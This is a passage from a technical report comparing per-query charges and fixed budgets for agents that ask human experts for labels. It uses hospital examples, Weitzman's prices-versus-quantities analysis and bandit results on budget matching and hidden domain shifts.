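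The implied price also depends on how well the agent plans. BAMCP, the older planning algorithm that almost never queried the expert in short runs, might need a charge near zero or even a subsidy to reach a 5% target, so a low c could reflect bad planning rather than cheap expertise.

### When some questions cost more than others

With a single c, every query has the same cost, however long the expert takes to answer. At 30 units an hour, expert time costs half a unit per minute. Suppose one answer takes 5 minutes and would add 3 units of reward, while another takes 30 minutes and would add 12. The short query costs 2.5 units and is worthwhile, while the long one costs 15 and isn't. A flat charge of 5 units would reverse both decisions, because it is more than the short query would add and less than the long one would.

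Schur and colleagues' methods allow a different cost for each action but require all the costs in advance. Their examples include a randomised test of an advertisement, which costs more if the audience is small and valuable. For human reviews, an engineer may have to predict the time from a visible feature, as Kapoor and colleagues did with message length. Such predictions can be poor, since a short contract may take longer to judge than a long one. An agent that looks for informative cases may also choose the ones that take experts longest.

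Recorded times can also overstate how long an expert worked. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records longer than 30 minutes from their timing figures, including one of more than two days. The lawyers had probably left the page open.

The form of a question can affect how long an expert takes as much as the item being judged does. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a list of criteria. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often (66.9% versus 54.2%). Part of this advantage may come from lawyers favouring longer documents, since the better documents tended to be longer. In a follow-up test that reversed which document was longer, about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. A comparison also shows only which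 output is better, so it isn't a direct substitute for a reward.

The time an expert spends on one item is partly a choice. In *Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic studied whether a learner can save time by requesting a label before the person has finished reading a document or watching a video, since people form an opinion gradually. A person interrupted early may be wrong or unable to answer, so the learner has to choose how long to let the person look as well as which item to ask about.

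Some costs don't depend on the number of queries. The experts who worked for Patwardhan and colleagues had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Suppose recruiting and training an expert costs £600. This adds 0.5 units to each query if it is spread over 300 queries, and 7.5 if it is spread over 20. The hospital should include the £600 when it decides whether to recruit the expert. Once the expert is trained, c should go back to 5, because an agent charged 12.5 per query would leave the expert idle.

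Each session may require set-up time. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to open the records and then 5 minutes per patient, a single query takes 20 minutes and costs 10 units. Twelve queries in one session take 75 minutes and cost about 3.1 units each. An agent that can wait should save its questions for one session, unless the delay would harm too many patients. *Joules-to-GDP* counts the time an expert spends on set-up, monitoring, correction and waiting when working with an AI system, and a fair measure of a query's cost should do the same.

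Being on call is another fixed cost. If a doctor receives £40 an hour to be available for eight hours, the hospital pays £320 even if the agent makes no queries. This sum should affect which shifts the hospital books, while c should cover only the extra cost of interrupting the doctor. Krueger and colleagues suggest a variable query cost, which could rise when the doctor is busy or tired. It could also fall with practice, since half of the clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study reported becoming faster with experience.

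Some requests take far more of an expert's time than giving a verdict does. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study agents that can hand control to an expert. The cost of a handover would depend on how long the expert has to stay in control, which the agent may not be able to predict when it makes the request.

### Cheap experts and expensive ones

If several experts can answer the same question, the agent has to consider their accuracy as well as their price. Xiang and colleagues studied this while using a record of past actions to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Annotators could supply guesses about actions that the record didn't cover well. In a simulated clinic, the four kinds of annotator differed in price, bias (average error) and how much random variation they added beyond that of real rewards.

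| Price per annotation | Typical bias | Extra variance | Effect of buying more on the estimate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | Falls |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | Falls, then rises |
| 5 | 2 | 48 | Rises, then falls |
| 1 | 5 | 48 | Rises |

For one action considered on its own, the first annotation does no harm only if

bias² ≤ (1 − p) × [(1 + 1/n) × v − extra variance],

where p is the probability that the old policy chose the action, n is the number of real rewards on record for it, and v is their variance. Suppose that p is 0.2, n is 4 and v is 40. For the annotators priced at 20 and 10, the right-hand side is about 35 and 38, while their squared biases are 4 and 25, so both pass. For the two cheaper ones the right-hand side is only 1.6, so both fail.

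The price doesn't appear in this condition, so under these assumptions the cheapest annotator would make the estimate worse even if it were free, because the method averages annotations and real rewards with equal weight. If the annotator's reliability were known, the agent could give the annotator's answers less weight, and free answers would then do no harm.

With a budget of 10,000 and four annotators to choose from, Xiang and colleagues' method reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% compared with buying no annotations. This required knowing each annotator's bias and variance. When the method estimated them from a pilot instead, the reduction was still 19.1%. But the pilot used 20 annotations from each annotator for each of 500 combinations of patient type and action, which would cost 360,000 at the listed prices, or 36 times the main budget. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate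 reliability from far fewer answers, perhaps by assuming that an annotator makes similar errors in similar cases.

### Reviews that should not have a price

One objection to all these conversions is that some reviews should happen regardless of the charge. A patient may have a right to a doctor's opinion, or a hospital may want a person to approve anything irreversible. With a finite charge c, the agent skips any review whose expected benefit is less than c. It estimates that benefit from its own beliefs, so the charge is a poor safeguard when the review is meant to check those beliefs.

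The hospital can meet this objection by making certain reviews compulsory and applying the charge only to the rest. The compulsory reviews still use expert time, so if 200 of the 600 queries become compulsory and teach the agent nothing, 400 remain for learning. If lost reward is proportional to 1/√B, the shadow price of those 400 rises by a factor of about 1.8, for example from 5 to 9.2. The hospital doesn't have to convert a patient's right to a review into reward units, but it should know how much learning it gives up.

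Shah and colleagues' work shows that a buyer choosing on price alone would stop using clinicians to write marking criteria. A language model wrote a set for about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician. In later tests, rankings of notes based on the model's criteria matched those based on a clinician's about as closely as two clinicians' rankings matched each other. This was partly because most notes had become good enough to score near the maximum, which made clinicians agree less.

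Shah and colleagues recommend keeping enough clinician-written criteria to check the automated ones against, and call the proportion a "governance parameter". They leave the best proportion to further research. This is only partly a refusal to set a price, because the clinicians' criteria also have value as information, since they can reveal when the model's criteria have started to go wrong. That benefit is easy to miss if the two kinds of criteria have agreed so far.

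### Where to subtract the charge

Another objection is that an agent trained with a query charge in its reward will learn to avoid querying. This does happen with programs that only keep a running estimate of each action's value. In the earlier two-armed problem, such a program records the loss of 0.5 straight after a query but doesn't attribute the later gain of 1.375 to that query.

An engineer can avoid this effect by putting the charge in the part of the program that decides whether to query. BAMCP++, Schulze and Evans's planning algorithm, works this way. In each future it simulates, it subtracts c for every query and lets the simulated agent use the answer, so the total includes both the query's cost and its later benefit. A separate component learns which actions earn high rewards, and it trains on the reward without the charge. A high c therefore makes the agent query less often without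 lowering its estimates of the actions it queried.

A charge in the training reward can also work if the agent's state includes what it has learned and training gives it credit for everything that follows a query. Language model training often doesn't meet these conditions. When an expert scores one attempt during training, the score improves the model's later attempts, but the whole charge comes out of the reward for the attempt that requested it. Training on that reward discourages even very useful requests. A separate program that chooses which attempts to send to the expert avoids this problem.

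Keeping the charge separate also makes it easier to change. If the expert's fee doubles, the engineer can double c in the planner, whereas a policy trained at the old charge may need retraining unless it takes c as an input. The planner still has to estimate the value of an answer correctly. BAMCP also kept the charge in its planner but failed to do this.

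## Choosing between a charge and a budget under uncertainty

Suppose the hospital values an hour of a doctor's time at 20 units of reward. If it also knows how much the agent will gain from each hour of answers, it can either charge the agent 20 units an hour or work out how many hours the agent would use at that charge and make that number the limit. Apart from the gaps and ties described earlier, the two rules have the same result.

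The hospital usually has to choose between a charge and a budget before it knows how useful the answers will be. If queries turn out to be more valuable than it expected, an agent that pays a charge makes more of them until the marginal value of a query falls to the charge, and the doctors' bill rises. An agent with a fixed budget makes the same number of queries, so the bill doesn't change, but the agent misses queries that would have been worth more than they cost.

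### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Economists have studied this choice in pollution control, where a government can tax emissions or limit them. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the standard analysis. A planner wants a firm to produce something, such as cleaner air, and can either order a fixed amount or announce a price and let the firm decide how much to produce. The planner must commit to the amount or price before the firm discovers its costs. If the planner knew everything, it could get the same result either way.

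Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest aircraft, but the planner couldn't be sure how many would come, and too few would be a disaster. The planner does better to order the required number, even though some flights will cost more than necessary.

To make this precise, let s be the rate at which the firm's marginal cost rises with output, and let f be the rate at which the marginal benefit falls. Let σ² be the variance of the firm's marginal cost as the planner sees it. If both marginal curves are straight lines, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

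σ² × (s − f)/(2s²).

The price is better if marginal cost is the steeper curve, and the quantity is better if marginal benefit is.

### The same comparison for expert queries

The adaptation of this result to expert queries is original to this report. It relies on Weitzman's point about rationing petrol, that the two curves can swap roles as long as the controlled party knows one of them better than the planner does. Here the agent takes the place of the firm, and it has better information than the planner about the value of its queries.

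Let q be the hours of queries the agent makes in a week. The value of one more hour is a + θ − βq, where θ averages zero, has variance σ², and is visible to the agent but not to the hospital. One more hour of expert time costs m + κq, which rises with q because the doctors give up increasingly important work.

The best fixed amount, q̂, is where the expected marginal value equals the marginal cost, so a − βq̂ = m + κq̂. The hospital can impose q̂ as a cap, which the agent always fills because its queries are then free. Or it can set a charge of p = a − βq̂ per hour. The agent then asks until a + θ − βq = p, which gives

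q = q̂ + θ/β.

Now compare the two. At q̂, the marginal value exceeds the marginal cost by θ, and each further hour reduces this excess by β + κ. Using d extra hours therefore adds θd − (β + κ)d²/2 to the net reward. Substituting d = θ/β and averaging over θ gives

advantage of the charge = σ²(β − κ)/(2β²).

Take σ² = 4 and β = 2. If κ = 1, the charge is better by 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 units of reward a week. If κ = 4, the charge's advantage is 4 × (−2)/8 = −1, so the cap is better by 1 unit a week.

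These numbers come from an example in which a is 30 and θ is +2 in half of all weeks and −2 in the rest. An extra hour costs 15 + q in one hospital and 4q in another. In both, the best cap is five hours and the matching charge is 20.

| Cost of one more hour | Best hours (high-value week, low-value week) | Hours under the charge | Hours under the cap | Average loss with the charge | Average loss with the cap |
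|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + q (κ = 1) | 5h 40m, 4h 20m | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 4q (κ = 4) | 5h 20m, 4h 40m | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Under the charge, the agent overreacts to a high-value week. It adds a full hour because it doesn't account for the sixth hour being a greater burden on the doctors than the fifth. Under the cap, it doesn't react at all. The overreaction is the smaller mistake when κ is small.

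### When a charge goes badly wrong

Wrongly choosing the charge can do much more harm than wrongly choosing the budget. With σ² = 4 and κ = 1, the charge is never better by more than 0.5 units, whatever the value of β, but at β = 0.2 it is 40 units worse. The value of queries then falls so slowly that small changes in θ greatly change how many the agent makes. With the first hospital's costs, it would use 22.5 hours in one week and 2.5 in another. Weitzman noticed the same asymmetry and thought it would lead many planners to prefer quantities, to avoid very bad mistakes.

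This matters for learning agents because the marginal value of labels usually flattens out as they accumulate. With the earlier value curve, 20√B, if labels turn out to be worth 10% more than expected, the agent makes about 30 queries instead of 25 at a charge of 2, and 121 instead of 100 at a charge of 1.

The formula also assumes that θ is unrelated to the cost of expert time. A disease outbreak could make answers more valuable in the same weeks that doctors are busiest. The advantage of the charge then falls by the covariance of θ and that cost, divided by β. In the first hospital, the advantage disappears if an hour costs 0.5 units more than usual in high-value weeks and 0.5 less in low-value ones. Uncertainty about the doctors' costs that is unrelated to θ doesn't affect the comparison, because it harms both rules equally.

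A more serious assumption, at least for present methods, is that the agent judges the value of its queries correctly. Suppose its estimate of θ has an independent error with variance s². The advantage of the charge then falls by a further (β + κ)s²/(2β²). In the first hospital, an error with a standard deviation of about 1.15 cancels the advantage, although θ has a standard deviation of 2. The planning algorithms that asked far too seldom in short runs had a systematic bias, which is worse than independent error. A cap at least limits how much an agent with bad estimates can spend, though it doesn't make the agent ask the right questions.

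### A market rate and a single specialist

If the hospital buys labels from a large pool of doctors at a steady £120 an hour, κ is zero and the formula becomes σ²/(2β), which comes to 1 in the example. This is always positive, so the charge is better than the cap. No other rule could do better than the charge, because the agent faces the same cost as the hospital. The only requirement is that the hospital can pay a bill it can't predict.

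A single specialist with five hours a week is close to the opposite case. The marginal cost jumps after the fifth hour because the hospital can't buy a sixth at any ordinary price. With a charge of 20, the agent would request six hours in a high-value week, and somebody would have to refuse the extra hour. If the specialist has nothing else to do, the hospital should set a cap of five hours.

When specialists have other work, as most do, the hospital needs both a charge and a cap. Suppose other patients would gain 20 units from each of the five hours if the agent didn't use it. With only a cap, the agent uses all five hours every week. In a low-value week, the fifth hour adds only 19 units on average, so the hospital loses 1 unit. With a charge of 20 as well as the cap, the agent uses four hours in low-value weeks and five in high-value weeks, which is the best the hospital can do.

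### Combining the two

Another combination gives the agent an allowance and charges it only for what it uses beyond that. This suits a hospital that has some doctors under contract and can bring in others at a higher rate. Pollution permits can work the same way, with a tax, known as a safety valve, on emissions above the permitted amount. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, credits Roberts and Spence with showing in 1976 that the best combination can't be worse than a pure charge or a pure cap, since each is a special case of the combined scheme.

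Stranlund adds rules for setting the two parts when the marginal curves are straight lines. The allowance should be lower than the best pure cap. The charge for exceeding it should be higher than the best pure charge if the marginal damage from pollution rises, and equal to it if the marginal damage is constant. In the second hospital, where an extra hour costs 4q, the right allowance is 4 hours 40 minutes and the charge beyond it is about 21.3 an hour. The agent then uses the best number of hours in both kinds of week because θ takes only two values. With more values, the combination would only come close to the best number.

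Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that the case for quantities holds only under the artificial restriction that the charge must be the same for every unit. If the government can set a tax that rises with the harm, the tax is superior. The second hospital would then charge the agent 4q for the next hour after it has used q hours. The agent would stop where marginal value equals marginal cost, whatever θ was, and the hospital would gain a third of a unit a week over the cap.

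Weitzman had derived a similar schedule in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), which showed that, under linear assumptions, the best payment rule is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. For the second hospital, the total charge would be 20q + 2(q − 5)². Its slope is 20 + 4(q − 5) = 4q, which is the same rising charge as before. The rule becomes a fixed charge if the penalty weight is zero and a fixed quantity if the weight is very large.

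A rising charge is easy to apply to one agent, which only has to count its queries. But the hospital has to know κ, and if it has never measured what its doctors give up for the sixth hour, it may not know whether the charge should rise by 1 or by 4.

### Several projects sharing the same doctors

The case for a charge is stronger when several projects share the same doctors. Suppose that four projects draw on the second hospital's doctors, each has its own independent θ with variance 4, and their combined value curve has the same slope as before. If each project has a fixed quota, a busy project can't use the hours that a quiet one doesn't need. A common charge shifts those hours automatically. It also makes the total hours used steadier, because increases in some projects partly offset decreases in others.

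Weitzman's formula for many firms, adapted in the same way, gives the advantage of a common charge over separate quotas as

σ²/(2β) − κσ²/(2nβ²),

where n is the number of projects. With κ = 4 this is 1 − 2/n. One project does better with a cap, two projects do equally well with either, and four gain 0.5 units a week from the charge.

The hospital could do better than separate quotas by fixing the total at five hours and letting the projects bid for those hours, as firms do when they trade pollution permits. With four projects, this gains 0.75 units, so a cap on the total is still the better choice when κ is larger than β.

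Some questions take longer to answer than others, and the hospital may not know which projects the slow ones come from. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies this problem for pollution and similar harms. The regulator knows the average harm per unit of consumption but not who causes most of it, and judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. It may use any price schedule, including the rising ones that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Kang proves that the best policy is a ceiling with no intervention below it, because a tax could leave the heaviest consumers still consuming a great deal, and they might cause nearly all the harm.

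If the regulator knows that heavier consumers tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is instead a flat tax equal to the average harm. The opposite seems more likely for expert queries, because the most informative cases may also take doctors longest. That would favour a ceiling for each project. But a hospital that has recorded how long the answers took can charge for the minutes used, and it then has little reason to plan for the worst case.

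### Letting the agent save its allowance

In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) found that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does at least as well as letting a firm move permits freely between periods. His model has two periods, and the firm knows its costs in both from the start. The result bears on the intuition that a weekly cap is wasteful if the agent can't carry unused hours into the next week.

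The same formulas apply to the two hospitals if θ is independent from week to week. The table shows the expected gain over two weeks, compared with a cap of five hours in each.

| Cost of one more hour | Ten hours to divide freely | Charge of 20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + q | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4q | −1 | −2 |

Free carry-over has half the effect of a charge, whether that effect is helpful or harmful. It lets the agent use more hours in the week when they are more valuable, but it also makes the doctors' workload uneven, which adds a lot to their cost when κ is large. If the doctors' cost depends only on the total hours over both weeks, the unevenness adds nothing to it, and carry-over is always better than a weekly cap.

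A real agent doesn't know next week's θ, so it has to decide whether to use a query now or save it without knowing what kind of patient will come next.

### How spending at once can fail

In a stationary bandit, as described earlier, an agent loses nothing by making its queries first and then stopping. Efroni and colleagues extend this to patients who differ, provided each patient is an independent draw from the same population and nobody adjusts the budget in response to events. Under those conditions, an agent that queries whenever it has budget available has close to the best possible worst-case regret.

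The earlier example of a clinic that receives permissions only on days when it sees children violates these conditions, and Efroni and colleagues quantify the resulting loss. There are two kinds of patient and two treatments. In each round, a new permission arrives with probability one half. An adversary then sends a child if a permission has arrived and an adult if it hasn't. The agent uses each permission as soon as it arrives, so it never learns anything about adults.

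About half of the patients are adults. If one treatment always cures adults and the other never does, an agent that has to guess fails to cure about half of them. Its regret over T patients is therefore about T/4, and Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent can be forced to lose at least this much whatever bandit algorithm it uses. With 1,000 patients, that is 250 lost recoveries, even though the hospital paid for about 500 evaluations. Saving one evaluation for an adult would have been enough to find the right treatment.

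The loss is the same if patients arrive at random and someone, such as a paediatric department that funds the doctors, releases permissions only for children.

### Matching confidence to the budget

Efroni and colleagues' remedy is the confidence-budget matching rule described earlier, which makes the agent ask only if its range of plausible values is wide enough relative to its budget. When permissions arrive over time, the threshold is

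α/√B(t),

where B(t) is the total number of queries released so far and α depends on the size of the problem. Each arm's equal share of the budget therefore grows as permissions arrive.

With two kinds of patient and two treatments, the agent in effect reserves a quarter of its allowance for each of the four combinations. Suppose it has received 200 permissions after 400 patients. Once it has 50 results for each treatment in children, it stops asking about children, which leaves the other 100 permissions for adults.

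The agent can't overspend, because the four shares add up to the budget. Its regret is also bounded. Whenever it doesn't ask, the range for the chosen treatment is narrower than α/√B(t), and an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest plausible value can't lose much more than the width of that range. If permissions arrive in half of all rounds, these losses add up to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the run 100 times as long raises this bound about tenfold, but it raises the loss of the agent that spends at once 100-fold.

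The rule doesn't use forecasts of future permissions. This does little harm to its worst-case performance, because Efroni and colleagues' lower bounds apply even to agents that know the whole schedule in advance.

This protection can leave queries unused. If no adults ever come, half of the allowance is wasted. The constants in the proof also restrict queries much more than these equal shares do. For a plain bandit with 200 evaluations and two treatments, they would let the agent query only about 14 times, so an engineer would have to choose a much smaller α in practice.

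### Hidden changes of topic

The confidence-budget matching rule reserves queries for cases that may never occur. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains*, study a program that predicts a number for each item in a stream, such as the rating that goes with a product review. After each prediction, the program can pay to see the correct answer. The items come from several domains, such as reviews of groceries and video games, which may alternate. The program should ask more whenever the domain changes, but it isn't told when this happens.

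QuFUR estimates how large the squared error of its prediction might be, then queries with probability α times that estimate, capped at 1. Here α is 1/c, the number of queries whose combined cost equals one unit of regret, where c is the cost per query. If c is 0.1 and the estimated squared error is 0.05, QuFUR queries half of the time. Over a whole run, the bounds on regret and on total query charges are about equal. This matches the earlier formula for how the total divides, because regret in this problem falls as 1/B instead of 1/√B.

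The benefit comes from domains that differ in length and difficulty. Suppose that 100 items come from a domain with 100 relevant features, and 9,900 come from a domain with only one. With 200 queries, someone who knew all this would ask about every item in the first domain and about one in a hundred in the second. Querying both at the same rate would leave only two queries for the first domain. The uneven split gives a regret bound about 25 times lower, and QuFUR matches that bound, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing which item belongs to which domain.

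With a fixed budget, the right α depends on the lengths and difficulties of the domains, which the program doesn't know. Chen and colleagues solve this by running many copies of the rule side by side:

1. Each copy has its own α, and each value is twice the one before. For 1,000 items this takes about 30 copies.
2. Each copy may request only an equal share of the budget. With 300 queries, that is ten each.
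3. The program buys a label if any copy requests it, and all the copies learn from every label.

Copies with a high α use up their shares early and stop querying, while those with a low α hardly query. A copy with an α somewhere in between has a share that lasts for about the whole run, and the program does at least as well as that copy would have done alone. Each copy combines a charge with a cap, and the method tries all the charges at once so that it doesn't have to find the right one. This adds only a logarithmic factor.

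Chen and colleagues tested the single-α version on artificial data, product reviews, rotated images of digits and school portraits from different decades. With the same number of labels, it had lower total error than querying at a constant rate or querying until the labels ran out. On the digits, its query rate jumped when the rotation changed. They chose domains of very unequal length, where their theory predicts the largest savings. In other cases, they describe the method as competitive rather than best.

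QuFUR also needs a single rule that gives correct predictions in every domain. New domains may appear, but the correct answers in old ones must not change. If a drug gradually stopped working, QuFUR's uncertainty estimate would stay low, so nothing would prompt it to check its old results.

### Where the price argument stops applying

The comparison between a charge and a cap assumed that the agent could see θ before deciding how many queries to make. In the clinic, the value of saving a query depends on patients who haven't arrived yet. An adversary who reacts to the agent's behaviour chooses those patients, rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution, so there is no σ² to put into the formula.

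The formula also treats queries as interchangeable, counting only their total number. The agent that used every permission on children filled its cap and still lost T/4, while another agent with the same number of permissions could have lost very little. The first agent did badly because when it could ask was linked to what it needed to know. The original comparison ruled out such a link by assuming that the shocks to value and cost were independent.

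A change of topic also breaks the assumption that surprises move the value curve up or down without changing its slope. The first few labels on a new topic are very valuable and later ones much less so, no matter how flat the curve had become for the old topic.

The basic contrast between the two rules carries over. Suppose a stream of fixed length turns out to contain four times as many topics as expected, all of equal length and difficulty. According to Chen and colleagues' bounds, a program with a fixed charge makes about twice as many queries and has about twice the regret, while a program with a fixed budget makes no more queries and has about four times the regret.
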